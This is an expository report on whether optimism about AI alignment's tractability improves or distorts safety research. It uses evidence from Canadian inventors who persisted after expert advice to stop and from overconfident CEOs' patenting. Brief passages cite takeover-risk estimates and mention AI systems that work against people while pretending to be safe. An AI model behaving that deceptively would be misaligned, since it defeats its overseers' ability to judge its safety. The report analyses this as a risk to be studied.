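# Does optimism about tractability improve or distort AI safety research?

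## Optimism, tractability and the decisions they affect

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. It is a central part of AI safety research, which also includes monitoring models for misbehaviour and limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from a few per cent to more than half. Despite this uncertainty, people have to decide whether to work on the problem, for how long, and when a model is safe enough to release to the public.

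Optimism here means expecting a better outcome than the evidence supports. A hopeful expectation that the evidence does support is called "justified". Someone who expects a hard problem to be solvable is more likely to start on it and to keep going after a failure, but also more likely to trust a result that needed another check. Whether optimism helps or harms research depends on what a person is hopeful about and which decision the hope affects.

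### Going well anyway, or going better with work

A person who is optimistic about alignment may believe that things will probably go well at the present level of effort, or that more work would make a good outcome much more likely. The first belief is about difficulty, which is how unlikely a good outcome is at the present level of effort. The second is about tractability, which is how much an extra unit of effort raises the chance of solving the problem. *Tractability*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good, defines the term similarly, as how far a problem is "solvable by a given increase in the resources".

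Both beliefs appear in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article on the improving mood among researchers. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, expressed a belief in low difficulty. He had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment makes no further progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, expressed the other belief, saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". A person can believe this and still think the present course is bad.

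In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) described five scenarios, each with less willingness to spend effort on safety than the last, and estimated the risk of an AI takeover in each. Charbel Raphael lists the same risks in a table, with a probability for each scenario.

| Scenario | Effort it assumes | Probability | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Strong international cooperation, about 10 years for safety work | 5% | 7% |
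| Plan B | US government secures 1–3 years of lead time | 10% | 13% |
| Plan C | Leading company spends its 2–9 month lead on safety | 25% | 20% |
| Plan D | Small team inside a company, with limited computing power | 45% | 45% |
| Plan E | Almost no dedicated effort | 15% | 75% |

The average risk across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, is about 38%, which is a gloomy default. But the risk is 68 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan E, which gives a lot of hope that effort could reduce it. The 68 points do not measure what research alone could do, because the scenarios also differ in politics and speed, and the numbers are one person's judgement. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, warned in Transformer's article against assuming that a tractable problem is easy: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

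The two beliefs also interact. A research programme of fixed size might raise the chance of success from 98% to 99% if alignment is easy, from 30% to 50% if it is moderately hard, and from 1% to 1.2% if it is very hard. The gain is 20 percentage points in the middle case and at most 1 in the others. People who think alignment is easy and people who think it is very hard therefore both have reason to think the programme would achieve little, and researchers have stopped alignment work for each reason. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which grades scenarios by how hard alignment is in them, also makes the case for putting more effort into the intermediate ones, where the easiest ways of building powerful AI produce systems that work against people while pretending to be safe.

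A simple model gives a reason to expect this pattern. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) developed it to compare ways of improving humanity's long-run future, but the arithmetic applies to any outcome that either happens or does not. Suppose a unit of effort doubles the odds of success, wherever they start. A 98% chance (odds of 49 to 1) then rises to 99% (98 to 1), a 30% chance (3 to 7) rises to 46% (6 to 7), and a 1% chance rises to roughly 2%. The increase is 16 percentage points in the middle case and one point in each of the others. In general, if p is the chance of success and a unit of effort shifts the logarithm of the odds by α, a little more effort raises p by α × p(1 − p) per unit. This is largest at p = 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

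In the very hard world above, the programme raised the odds of success by only about a fifth, so the odds were low and responded little to effort. The two often go together, but they need not. Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems, so a low chance of success does not by itself show that effort is wasted.

A middling chance of success doesn't show that effort is useful either. Forethought's example is a campaigner who wants a city council to pass a bill. The members may be undecided, or they may all follow the mayor, who has already chosen a side that the campaigner doesn't know. She might give even odds in both cases, but lobbying does far more when the members are undecided. In the model, the expected gain is proportional to m(1 − m) minus the variance of her beliefs about p, the chance of success, where m is her average estimate of p. For an alignment researcher who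 is sure that the chance of success is 50%, the formula gives 0.25. Another researcher who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 98% would also report 50%, but the formula gives about 0.02, some thirteen times less. The two would give the same answer in a survey but have good reason to make different career choices.

Effective altruists formally define tractability as the share of the remaining problem that a given percentage increase in effort removes. Raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% halves the chance of failure, and so does raising it from 80% to 90%, so the two are equally tractable under that definition if they take the same percentage increase in effort. In this report, tractability refers to the gain in percentage points, which is ten times larger in the second case.

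### Three ways to be too confident

Researchers can misjudge themselves as well as the problem. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) separated three errors that psychologists had often treated as one.

Overestimation is believing that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. In *Overconfident about overconfidence*, Collins reports that professional golfers believe they sink about 75% of their six-foot putts, when the true figure is nearer 55%. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to other people. Collins's example is that 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. (Most drivers can be better than the mean if a few are very bad, but most can't be better than the median.) Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, people might be asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the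 length of the Nile. In the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, such ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks but underestimate how they rank against others. On easy tasks, they tend to slightly underestimate their scores but overestimate their rank. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question trivia quizzes each, some easy and some very hard, and based part of their pay on how accurately they guessed their own scores. On the hard quizzes, participants scored 0.71 on average and thought they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. In an earlier experiment on ranking that Moore and Healy cite, students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student.

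Their explanation doesn't assume that people are vain. Suppose a student expects to score 5, but the quiz is so hard that she and everyone else score 1. She has only a rough impression of how she did, so she sensibly guesses a score between her expectation and that impression, say 2. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, say 3. She therefore overestimates her own score but also believes she did worse than the others.

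If researchers behave like quiz takers, a problem as hard as alignment should lead people in the field to overrate their progress and capable people outside it to assume wrongly that others are better suited to the work. This is a guess based on trivia questions, and years of specialist training may make researchers behave differently.

### Calibrated and motivated beliefs

A belief is calibrated when its strength matches how often beliefs held that strongly turn out true. A forecaster's 70% forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A belief is motivated when a person holds it partly because doing so is pleasant, useful or profitable. For example, a homeowner about to sell might decide that a damp patch in the cellar is only condensation, partly because a leak would lower the sale price.

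A motivated belief can still be correct, as the homeowner's may be about the damp, and a mistake can have no motive, like that of the student who guessed 2. Calibration and motive also take different evidence to detect. Calibration can be measured only over many predictions with known outcomes. Forecasters have thousands of these, but alignment researchers have none on the question that matters most, because nobody has yet tried to align a system far beyond human ability in every field. Motive can be detected by whether a belief changes with incentives. If the homeowner would have diagnosed rising damp as a buyer, her interest in the sale was partly responsible for her belief.

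### Five decisions

People's beliefs about the odds of success can change whether they enter the field, which project they choose, whether they persist after bad news, how fast they work, and whether they release the product.

Whether people enter a field depends heavily on how they rank themselves against others. *Overconfidence* (Collins) describes evidence that too few people entered competitive markets that appeared difficult, because they ranked themselves too low. Some optimism might correct that. Which project a researcher chooses depends more on beliefs about the problem. Someone who thinks current methods nearly suffice will refine them, while someone who thinks they will fail against more capable systems will look for something else, even if it is less likely to produce a result this year.

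Persistence means continuing to spend time or money on a project after bad news about it, and here a hopeful belief should change as the work goes on. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a way to see how fast. If a problem is solved all at once when total effort reaches some threshold, and nobody knows that threshold even to the nearest factor of ten, it may be reasonable to treat each factor of ten as equally likely to contain it. If the threshold lies somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling of effort within that range adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. But each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, so the chance of success per researcher-year falls. After 100 researcher-years without success, the next researcher-year has roughly a 1 in 460 chance of solving the problem. After 1,000,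 the chance is about 1 in 2,300.

The calculation assumes that a solution exists. If there is only a 25% chance of that, the work is worth a quarter as much, and failed attempts should lower the estimate further. One commenter on the post imagined an engineer trying to design a bridge within harsh constraints, whose estimate starts at 25% and falls below 10% after a stretch of fruitless work. Optimism distorts the decision to persist if it keeps the engineer's estimate at 25% despite those failures.

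Decisions about pace cover how fast to develop AI and how much of a lead to give up for more checking. The company in Greenblatt's Plan C has two to nine months of lead to give up, and its leaders will give up less of it if they think alignment is easy. Release means making an AI model available to users. Internal use means running a model widely inside the company that built it, which can carry some of the same risks with fewer outsiders watching.

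### Why the same error costs more at release

Suppose a project costs 2 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. It is worth funding if its chance of success is above 2%. If the true chance is 1%, the expected return is 1, so the funder loses 1 on average.

Now suppose the project has produced a model. Releasing it gains 1 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not. If p is the chance that it is safe, release breaks even when p = 100(1 − p), which makes p just over 99%. If the true chance is 95%, which most people would call confident, the expected result is 0.95 − 5, a loss of about 4.

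Suppose the funder and the developer are both too optimistic by ten percentage points. If the funder believes a project has a 10% chance of success when it has none, she loses her whole stake of 2. If she believes the chance is 15% and it is really 5%, her error does no harm, because the project was worth funding anyway. If the developer believes a model is 99.5% likely to be safe when the true figure is 89.5%, the developer loses 9.6 on average, and 100 if the model is unsafe. Other people may bear most of that loss. When five developers judge the same risk separately, the most optimistic of them can decide for everyone.

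Pessimism, by contrast, does more damage in funding decisions than in release decisions. A funder who turns down a project with a true 20% chance of success gives up an expected 18, while a developer who holds back a safe model gives up 1. On these payoffs, a field would want hopeful people choosing projects and suspicious people approving releases, but the same people often do both.

The payoffs are invented, and the argument depends on them. The funder's loss stays small only if she stops renewing, because ten renewals at 2 each come to 20. The developer's loss is 100 only if the harm is hard to undo. Leike told Transformer that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". If the company notices the fault in a bad release and repairs it, so that the loss is 5 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 99% to about 83%. Much of the disagreement over release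 is about how large that loss would be. Leike added that researchers are still working "on easy mode", with models that are not really superhuman. A mistake with a stronger system may leave nobody able to repair it. For losses of that kind, even Dalrymple's reduced estimate is high. Transformer points out that a 5% chance of human extinction could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

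### What counts as output

If optimism makes people do more research, the gain depends on whether we measure papers, working methods or reduced risk. Papers are the easiest to count. Establishing that a method works is harder, because someone has to test it on models other than the ones its inventors used, preferably more capable ones. Reduced risk is the purpose of the research, but it is the hardest to observe because it is the difference between the chance of catastrophe with the research and the chance without it, and only one of those situations exists.

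More alignment research, even if it produces methods that work, does not necessarily reduce risk. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* finds it plausible that the first AI systems to transform the economy will be "really dumb" in many ways, and so useful without having the most dangerous abilities. On that view, automated alignment research, done by AI systems, looks viable. The paper says explicitly that this is not a belief that "Alignment will be solved by default". A commenter objected that more of this research might not help, because their impression was that most alignment research so far has helped people make AI more capable about as much as it has helped people make it safe. For instance, a technique that gets models to follow instructions reliably makes them both safer and easier to sell. In reply to similar doubts, the author said that companies and society may grow more worried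 and shift the balance of research towards safety. The commenter's impression is not based on a count, which would require working out how much safer each method made the next model and how much sooner it let a company build one.

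## Inventors who were told to stop

Optimism can keep people working on a project after they have good reason to stop. To measure how often it does, researchers need records of what people did after receiving reliable bad news. Such records exist for independent inventors in Canada who paid experts to assess their ideas. The experts advised most of these inventors to give up.

### How the grades worked

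The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, launched its Inventor's Assistance Program in 1976 and had evaluated more than 13,000 ideas by 2000. According to *Innovation Exit* (Åstebro and Simons, 2003), the successful ones included a new milk container, a meat tenderness tester and a padded T-shirt for hockey players. In 1995 the program charged about US$185 per evaluation, which covered roughly half of its expenses, and the Canadian government paid the rest. The average client had already spent C$6,625 on the invention.

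*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes the procedure. An analyst, usually an engineer, read the inventor's description and any sketches or test reports, and compared the idea with similar ones in a library of past reviews. The analyst avoided talking to the inventor in order to stay detached. The analyst then gave the idea ratings on 37 points, such as whether it worked better than the alternatives and whether it could be patented, and an overall grade from A to E. No formula turned the ratings into the grade, but a critical flaw on any point usually meant a D or E. Colleagues criticised the assessment at a meeting before the inventor received it.

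Researchers later telephoned the inventors and asked whether they had ever started to sell the invention.

| Grade | Advice | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | Go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | Doubtful; do not develop further | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
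| E | Stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the earlier period, 30% of the ideas rated A, B or C reached the market, compared with under 4% of those rated D or E. If a rating of A, B or C counts as a forecast of success, the analysts were correct for 79% of the ideas. Predicting failure every time would have been correct for 89%, but would have missed all 60 successes, 45 of which the analysts identified.

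The grades were much less informative in the later period. The analysts gave a D or E to 84% of ideas, including 26 of the 40 that reached the market. An idea with one of those grades had about a 7% chance of reaching the market, not far below the 9% for all ideas.

Discouraging advice could also cause the failure it predicts, if inventors give up because of it. Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate that this effect was small and that inventors' efforts depended mostly on the quality of their ideas.

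Åstebro and Koehler concluded that the analysts ranked ideas well but were themselves too hopeful. They thought the analysts had focused on the details of each idea and neglected how rarely any idea succeeds. In the earlier period, the analysts gave 26% of ideas an A, B or C, but only 11% of ideas reached the market. However, a C indicated only modest returns, and the senior analyst had expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed. The apparent optimism may come from treating a C as a forecast of success.

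### Who carried on

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) surveyed inventors about what they did after the advice. The sample contained 820 of the service's clients, according to *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014). Of the inventors whom the service advised to stop, 29% kept spending money on their inventions and 51% kept spending time on them.

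The survey covered optimism, overconfidence and past spending as possible reasons why inventors continued after being told to stop. Inventors were more optimistic and more overconfident than the general population. After the advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Past spending also had an effect. Inventors who had already put in $10,000, for example, spent another $10,000. Overconfidence in their own judgement had no effect.

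In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Adomdza likewise found that more optimistic inventors were more likely to continue, and found no effect of overconfidence. Inventors with an illusion of control, who overestimate their influence over outcomes, were also more likely to continue. This is weak confirmation, because the thesis also drew on clients of a Canadian evaluation service and may have used some of the same people.

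These are correlations, and a survey can't rule out other explanations as well as a laboratory experiment can. For example, an encouraging conversation with a shop owner could make an inventor both more hopeful and more willing to spend. The advice may also have been weaker than it sounds. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza called it "highly diagnostic", which fits the grades from 1989 to 1993. But their inventors probably came from the later survey, when clients who got a D or E learned little more than that most inventions fail.

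Some of those who continued may not have expected to make money. At least 22% of the discouraged inventors kept spending time but no money, as people do with a hobby. Åstebro and colleagues list the pleasure of creating and controlling a business as one reason people accept low returns from it. They found no single explanation for all the evidence.

### Why optimism mattered and overconfidence did not

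Overconfidence may have had no effect because this kind is close to overprecision, which makes people hold on to their opinions, whatever those are. It can make it easier for an inventor to ignore an expert, but an inventor who is too sure that her invention is poor will stop sooner, whereas optimism always raises the expected reward for carrying on.

The grades from 1989 to 1993 show how optimism can survive good advice. Of the ideas that reached the market, 25% had a D or E, compared with 79% of those that failed. A D or E should therefore cut an inventor's odds of success to about a third of what they were (0.25 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.32). Consider three inventors who each receive one:

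- A realist starts from the average chance of 11%, accepts the advice and ends at about 4%.
- A stubborn realist also starts at 11%, ignores the advice and stays at 11%.
- An optimist starts at 50%, gives the advice exactly the weight it deserves and ends at 24%.

The optimist who takes the grade into account is still more than twice as hopeful as the realist who ignores it. With the less informative grades of the later period, the optimist's estimate would end at 43%.

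The example doesn't fully explain the result, because ignoring the advice still leaves the stubborn realist with a higher estimate than the other realist. The effect may have been too small for the survey to detect, or people who overrate their judgement in general may not do so when judging their own inventions.

Åstebro and Simons found another sign of optimism among inventors who reached the market. Those whose development costs had been hard to predict were more likely to withdraw their products. The researchers' model predicts no such difference among inventors who are unbiased and indifferent to risk, because they have already paid those costs by the time a product is on sale. The difference would arise if inventors had been too hopeful about costs that were hard to estimate, but it would also arise if they liked taking risks.

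Neither finding shows that the inventors' beliefs were motivated. An inventor might overrate her chances because she wants to be rich, or because she doesn't know how few inventions reach the market.

### Money already spent

The link between past and later spending suggests sunk-cost bias as a rival explanation of persistence. People with this bias put more into a project than its prospects justify because of what they have already spent and cannot recover. *When Persistence Doesn't Pay* (Brosnan, 2018) describes an experiment that found this bias in rats, mice and humans. A pessimist with the bias might carry on only to avoid feeling that $10,000 had gone to waste.

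But past spending can predict later spending even if inventors are not biased. A new industrial machine costs more to develop at every stage than a new tissue holder, so its inventor will tend to spend more both before and after the advice to stop.

Selection can have the same effect. In an example from Åstebro and Simons, two inventors would each withdraw a product if it sold two units or fewer. One expects to sell four and the other six, with the same uncertainty. The first has a 14% chance of withdrawing and the second 0.4%. If development is cheap, both go ahead, but if it is expensive, only the second may find it worthwhile. Inventors with high sunk costs will therefore persist more often, even though neither inventor considers money already spent. The example is about products on sale, but inventors who spent a lot before their evaluation may also have had better reasons for hope.

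Persistence could also be a habit that usually works. CUHK Business School's *Why do we like to cling to failing plans* describes research suggesting that people learn to keep going after setbacks because long plans require some tolerance of failure. Criticism can also provoke effort. AlphaGalileo's *Want Entrepreneurs to Work Harder?* describes a study that found entrepreneurs become more committed when they hear that they will fail. Tim Michaelis, the study's corresponding author, suggested that people who identify with their business can take such a forecast almost as a personal attack.

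### What persistence earned

Åstebro calculated the returns on 1,091 inventions in *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003). Only 7–9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, six returned more than 1,400%, but 60% lost money, and the median return was −7%. Only about 30 of the 1,091 inventions made a profit. (The returns are annual rates, like the interest rate on a savings account.)

Anyone who had invested in all 1,091 inventions would still have earned 11.4% a year before tax, because the 30 or so profitable ones covered the losses on the rest. This is better than a safe investment, but worse than the long-run return on high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital.

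An inventor, however, usually has only one invention. Her chance of making a profit is about 3%, and the average return doesn't help her if she is among the other 97%. Founders backed by venture capital face a similar gamble with more money at stake. Åstebro and colleagues cite a study of American start-ups in which the founders' shares were worth $5.8 million on average but ended up worthless in almost three-quarters of cases. The researchers calculated that someone with an ordinary dislike of risk should turn the gamble down.

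*Skewness seeking* (Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which both students and executives took more risk when a lottery offered a rare large prize. A general love of risk did not explain their choices. An inventor who pursues an unlikely success may therefore know how poor the odds are.

Inventors whose inventions got poor grades had worse odds. Among inventions that reached the market, the median return was 26% for those with an A or B, −13.2% for those with a C and −28.5% for the few with a D. According to Åstebro and colleagues, follow-up data showed that inventors who carried on after being advised to stop earned little or nothing from their further efforts.

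The evidence is against persistence for the inventor, but it can't rule out a very rare, huge success. About 7% of the discouraged ideas in the later period reached the market, and about half of discouraged inventors kept working, so those who persisted had perhaps a 13% chance of reaching the market. At those odds, an inventor who spent another $10,000 would break even only if a marketed invention brought in about $77,000 on average. Most marketed inventions with a D lost money, so only a few very large winners could raise the average that far. If one discouraged invention in a thousand were such a winner, a sample of 400 would contain none about two times in three.

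The case is better for society, which does own the whole collection of inventions and can absorb the failures. Society also receives benefits that the inventor doesn't. *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, which uses Finnish data from 1988 to 2012, finds that inventors employed by firms receive only 8% of the private return on their inventions. Most of the rest goes to the firms' owners and other workers. Independent inventors presumably keep more, because they own the project, but their profits still don't include a product's value to its customers.

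Independent invention is also cheap. *Basic statistics on the success rate and profits for independent inventors* (Åstebro, 1998) found that independent inventions were four to eight times less likely to reach the market than those of established firms, but cost about an eighth as much to develop. If the cost ratio also holds for the failures, independent inventors get at least as many products to market per dollar as firms.

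This doesn't mean society should want inventors to ignore advice. Some kinds of invention, identifiable in advance, had significantly higher returns than the collection as a whole, and a dollar spent on an idea with an A would usually have done more good than one spent on an idea with a D. But if every inventor whose idea got a D or E had followed the service's advice between 1994 and 2001, 26 of the 40 products that reached the market would not have. Most of those 26 probably lost money, but the analysts could not have known which.

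### Founders and established firms

If optimism about one's own idea prolongs failing projects, companies less attached to an idea should give up on it sooner. Lowe and Ziedonis (2006) tested this in *Overoptimism and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Firms* by comparing University of California inventions developed by start-ups with those developed by established firms. The start-ups continued unsuccessful development for longer, but optimism did not appear to be the deciding factor in whether people founded a company.

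Lowe and Ziedonis noted that rational founders might behave the same way. An established firm can move its engineers to another project, while a start-up with only one technology may have to close. Founders could also profit without selling a successful product themselves, because many of the returns came after an established firm bought the start-up.

The contracts may also have differed. Goldfarb, Sampson and Ziedonis pointed out in *Incentives or Resources* (2012) that researchers in earlier studies could not observe how universities' licences governed the development work. If a university set stricter deadlines for established firms, for example, those firms would give up sooner even if their managers were as hopeful as the founders.

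### How far researchers resemble inventors

Researchers can also continue for too long. Perignat and Fleming (2022) argue in *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project* that scientific optimism makes people more likely to continue projects with a minimal chance of success, and that awareness of sunk-cost bias helps counter it.

But alignment researchers get less reliable advice than the inventors did. The Canadian analysts could compare an idea with thousands of past reviews, and a successful invention took about a year and a half to reach the market, so others could check the grades. Alignment researchers have no such record for systems far more capable than people. A reviewer who tells one of them to stop therefore has weaker grounds, and a researcher who carries on is ignoring less information. This also makes excessive optimism harder to correct. Informative advice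 brought the optimist in the earlier example down from 50% to 24%, but advice that is no better than a guess should leave her at 50%, however open-minded she is.

The inventors also bore most of their own losses. An inventor who wrongly believed in a new tissue holder might lose a few thousand dollars and some weekends. An alignment researcher who spends years on a hopeless method similarly loses her own time and usually a funder's money. But the inventors took no risk comparable to releasing an unsafe model, so their persistence is better evidence about how optimists choose research projects than about how they decide whether to release a model.

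## Overconfident chief executives and their firms' patents

The Canadian inventors mostly risked their own money on a single idea. The chief executive officer (CEO) of a large company spends shareholders' money on many ideas and can move a whole research department from one to another. Several economists have found that firms with overconfident CEOs get more patents, but there is also evidence that these CEOs buy other companies in deals that cost their shareholders money.

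### Inferring confidence from stock options

Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who makes acquisitions?*, inferred CEOs' overconfidence from how the CEOs invested their own money rather than from a quiz, which few CEOs would take.

CEOs receive part of their pay in stock options, which give them the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If that price is $100 and the shares later trade at $170, a CEO can use the option to buy a share, sell it and keep the $70 difference. Most options last ten years, and CEOs can use them fully after four.

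An ordinary investor has good reason to wait before exercising stock options, because the share price may rise further. But a CEO can't sell her options or legally bet against the company's shares to protect herself, and her salary and reputation already depend on the same firm. If she has a normal dislike of risk, she should exercise the options once the price has risen far enough and invest the money elsewhere.

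Malmendier and Tate calculated that a moderately cautious CEO with two-thirds of her wealth in company stock should exercise options with five years left if the shares are 67% above the fixed price. A CEO who doesn't is a "Holder 67". A "Longholder" keeps options until their final year even though the shares are at least 40% above the fixed price. For the options Longholders kept, the shares were a median of 253% above the fixed price when the final year began.

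In Moore and Healy's terms, this is evidence of overestimation rather than overprecision. Overestimation is close to what this report calls optimism, which predicted how much the discouraged inventors spent. This is also stronger evidence than a CEO's public statements, because she is betting her own money.

### Innocent reasons to hold options

CEOs might also hold options for reasons that have nothing to do with overconfidence. Malmendier and Tate tested several of them.

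| Other reason to hold | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Inside information that the shares will rise | On average, holding earned no more than exercising earlier and investing in an index of large US companies |
| Delaying tax on the profit | Tax gives no reason to buy other companies, but holders bought more of them |
| Signalling to investors that the firm's deals are good | Investors reacted worse to holders' acquisitions |
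| Procrastination | More than 68% of Longholders had made other trades in their personal portfolios in the previous two years |
| Tolerance of risk | It doesn't explain why holders preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash rather than shares |

The evidence on inside information is also useful for studies of patents. A CEO who knew of a coming breakthrough might hold her options, and her firm might later receive the patents, but she should also have made money by waiting to exercise the options.

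Risk tolerance is harder to rule out. A CEO who doesn't mind risk would hold options longer and fund riskier research, even if she judged the odds correctly. Malmendier and Tate's argument against this explanation relies on how CEOs behave when they buy companies, so it doesn't rule out risk tolerance as an explanation for patents.

### More patents, and more citations

Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, applied the Holder 67 measure to 290 large American firms and their 627 CEOs between 1980 and 1994. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, because heavily cited patents tend to be more valuable.

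Firms with overconfident CEOs had about twice as many citation-weighted patents as other firms in the same industries. Part of this gap came from differences that predated the study. The gap fell to 48% after allowing for each firm's earlier patenting, and to 28% after also allowing for past research spending, firm size and the CEO's age and tenure. Galasso and Simcoe summarise their results as a 25–35% increase in citation-weighted patents associated with an overconfident CEO's arrival.

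The increase had several sources. Overconfident CEOs spent about 18% more on research, and their firms filed about 20% more patents for a given amount of past spending. Each patent also received about 20% more citations.

Galasso and Simcoe argue that overconfident CEOs took their firms in new technological directions instead of persisting unreasonably with old ones. These firms' patents did draw on a wider range of earlier technologies. A second test gave weaker support, because the share of patents that mostly cited the firm's own work was not smaller overall under overconfident CEOs. It fell in competitive industries and rose in highly profitable ones, by only a few percentage points in each case.

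### Why a confident CEO might innovate more

Galasso and Simcoe explain the extra patents with a model of a CEO's career. Investors think a CEO is as likely to be talented as not. She can keep the existing strategy, from which they learn nothing about her talent, or try something new at some personal sacrifice. If she succeeds, investors think better of her and her pay rises. If she fails, she has to move to another industry for less money. An overconfident CEO thinks she is probably talented, so she underestimates the risk of failure.

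Suppose investors would pay a CEO $10 million if they knew she was talented and nothing if they knew she wasn't. If they think she has a 50% chance of being talented, she earns $5 million by changing nothing. A talented CEO who innovates succeeds 80% of the time and an untalented one 40%, so a CEO who succeeds is two-thirds likely to be talented and earns $6.7 million. One who fails earns $4 million elsewhere. A realistic CEO also puts her chance of being talented at 50%, so she expects to succeed 60% of the time and earn $5.6 million on average. She will innovate if her personal cost is below $0.6 million. A CEO who is 75% sure of her talent expects to succeed 70% of the time and will accept a higher cost.

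| | Highest cost a realistic CEO accepts | Highest cost an overconfident CEO accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak competition: untalented CEOs succeed 40% of the time | $0.60 million | $0.87 million |
| Strong competition: untalented CEOs succeed 20% of the time | $1.00 million | $1.60 million |

Overconfidence makes more difference when competition is strong because success is then better evidence of talent and brings a larger reward. This prediction depends on competition lowering untalented CEOs' chances of success more than talented CEOs'. If it lowers everyone's chances by the same proportion, the prediction reverses.

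The data fit the original prediction. Galasso and Simcoe used profit margins to measure competition, assuming that rivals force margins down. Their estimates imply that in industries with a typical margin of 6%, firms with overconfident CEOs had about 59% more citation-weighted patents than other firms with the same research spending. The advantage was about 26% at a margin of 11% and disappeared at 16%.

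In the model, overconfidence could also help shareholders by offsetting a CEO's excessive caution. A realistic CEO may reject a good project because failure would damage her career, even though shareholders with many investments would barely notice the loss. A CEO who overestimates her talent can be more willing to accept it. But if she would not otherwise be too cautious, her overconfidence leads her to accept bad projects.

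### Did the CEOs cause the patents?

A company with promising laboratories might hire an overconfident CEO, who would then get credit for patents that were already on the way. To check for this, Galasso and Simcoe looked at 28 firms where an overconfident CEO replaced one who was not overconfident or whom they could not classify. The firms included Colgate-Palmolive, where Reuben Mark took over in 1984, and Intel, where Andrew Grove took over in 1987.

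After the change, citation-weighted patents rose 55% more at these firms than at firms whose new CEO was not overconfident. The two groups' trends did not clearly differ beforehand. The unweighted number of patents rose less, and the difference from other firms could be due to chance. A few firms could also account for much of the result, because patents are very unevenly spread. In the full sample, the median was one patent a year and the average was 28.

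The link was also stronger where CEOs had more control. Among CEOs who were also chairman and president, the overconfident ones had about 63% more citation-weighted patents than the others. Among the rest, the gap was about 14% and could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense if CEOs' decisions produced the patents, but there would be little reason for it if patents had made the CEOs confident.

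But these comparisons leave out 323 of the 627 CEOs. Someone can count as a Holder 67 only after the share price has risen by 67%, and Galasso and Simcoe could not classify CEOs whose share price had not risen enough or whose tenure was too short. The excluded CEOs could include overconfident ones who lost their jobs when their first big project failed. The study therefore compares overconfident and realistic CEOs who had all prospered for a while, and it can't show how often overconfidence led to an early failure.

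### Only in some industries

Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) asked the same question in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* They used data from 1993 to 2003 and added a second measure of overconfidence, based on whether the press more often described a CEO as confident or as cautious. With both measures, they found that firms with overconfident CEOs invested more in research and got more patents and citations for the money. These firms' share prices were also more volatile, as one would expect if their CEOs chose riskier projects.

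The extra patents appeared only in innovative industries, which the researchers defined as those whose average patent received more citations than the median industry's that year. According to the paper's Internet Appendix, the option measure predicted roughly 18% more patents in these industries and the press measure roughly 50% more, after allowing for the firm's share returns during the CEO's tenure. In other industries, neither measure predicted a significant increase.

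The definition classifies some industries oddly. Computers and electronics counted as innovative in all 11 years, but so did household and office furniture. Chemicals and pharmaceuticals counted in only two of those years. The industries without a measurable benefit therefore include some that depend heavily on research.

Rising share prices also complicate the measures of overconfidence, because they make options more valuable and may lead journalists to call a CEO confident. When the researchers controlled for returns in each of the past five years, the option measure still predicted about 14% more patents in innovative industries, but the statistical support was weaker. Across all industries, the increase could be due to chance. The researchers considered this test too strict, because past returns may include investors' reaction when a firm appointed a CEO they expected to innovate.

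### Is it the CEO or the firm?

If holding options reveals a lasting trait, a CEO who changes companies should behave similarly at both. *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, by Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek, examines 35 CEOs who had served at two firms and had at least three years of data at each. The Holder 67 measure classified 57% of them as overconfident at one firm but not at the other, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin at each firm.

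CEOs tended to hold their options at firms with strong cash flow, good growth prospects and little debt. Such firms may also patent more, whoever runs them. Galasso and Simcoe reduced this problem by allowing for differences between firms, but a firm's prospects can change at about the time it changes its CEO. Alternatively, overconfidence may be real but temporary, if CEOs overrate themselves while business is good and become more realistic when their firms struggle.

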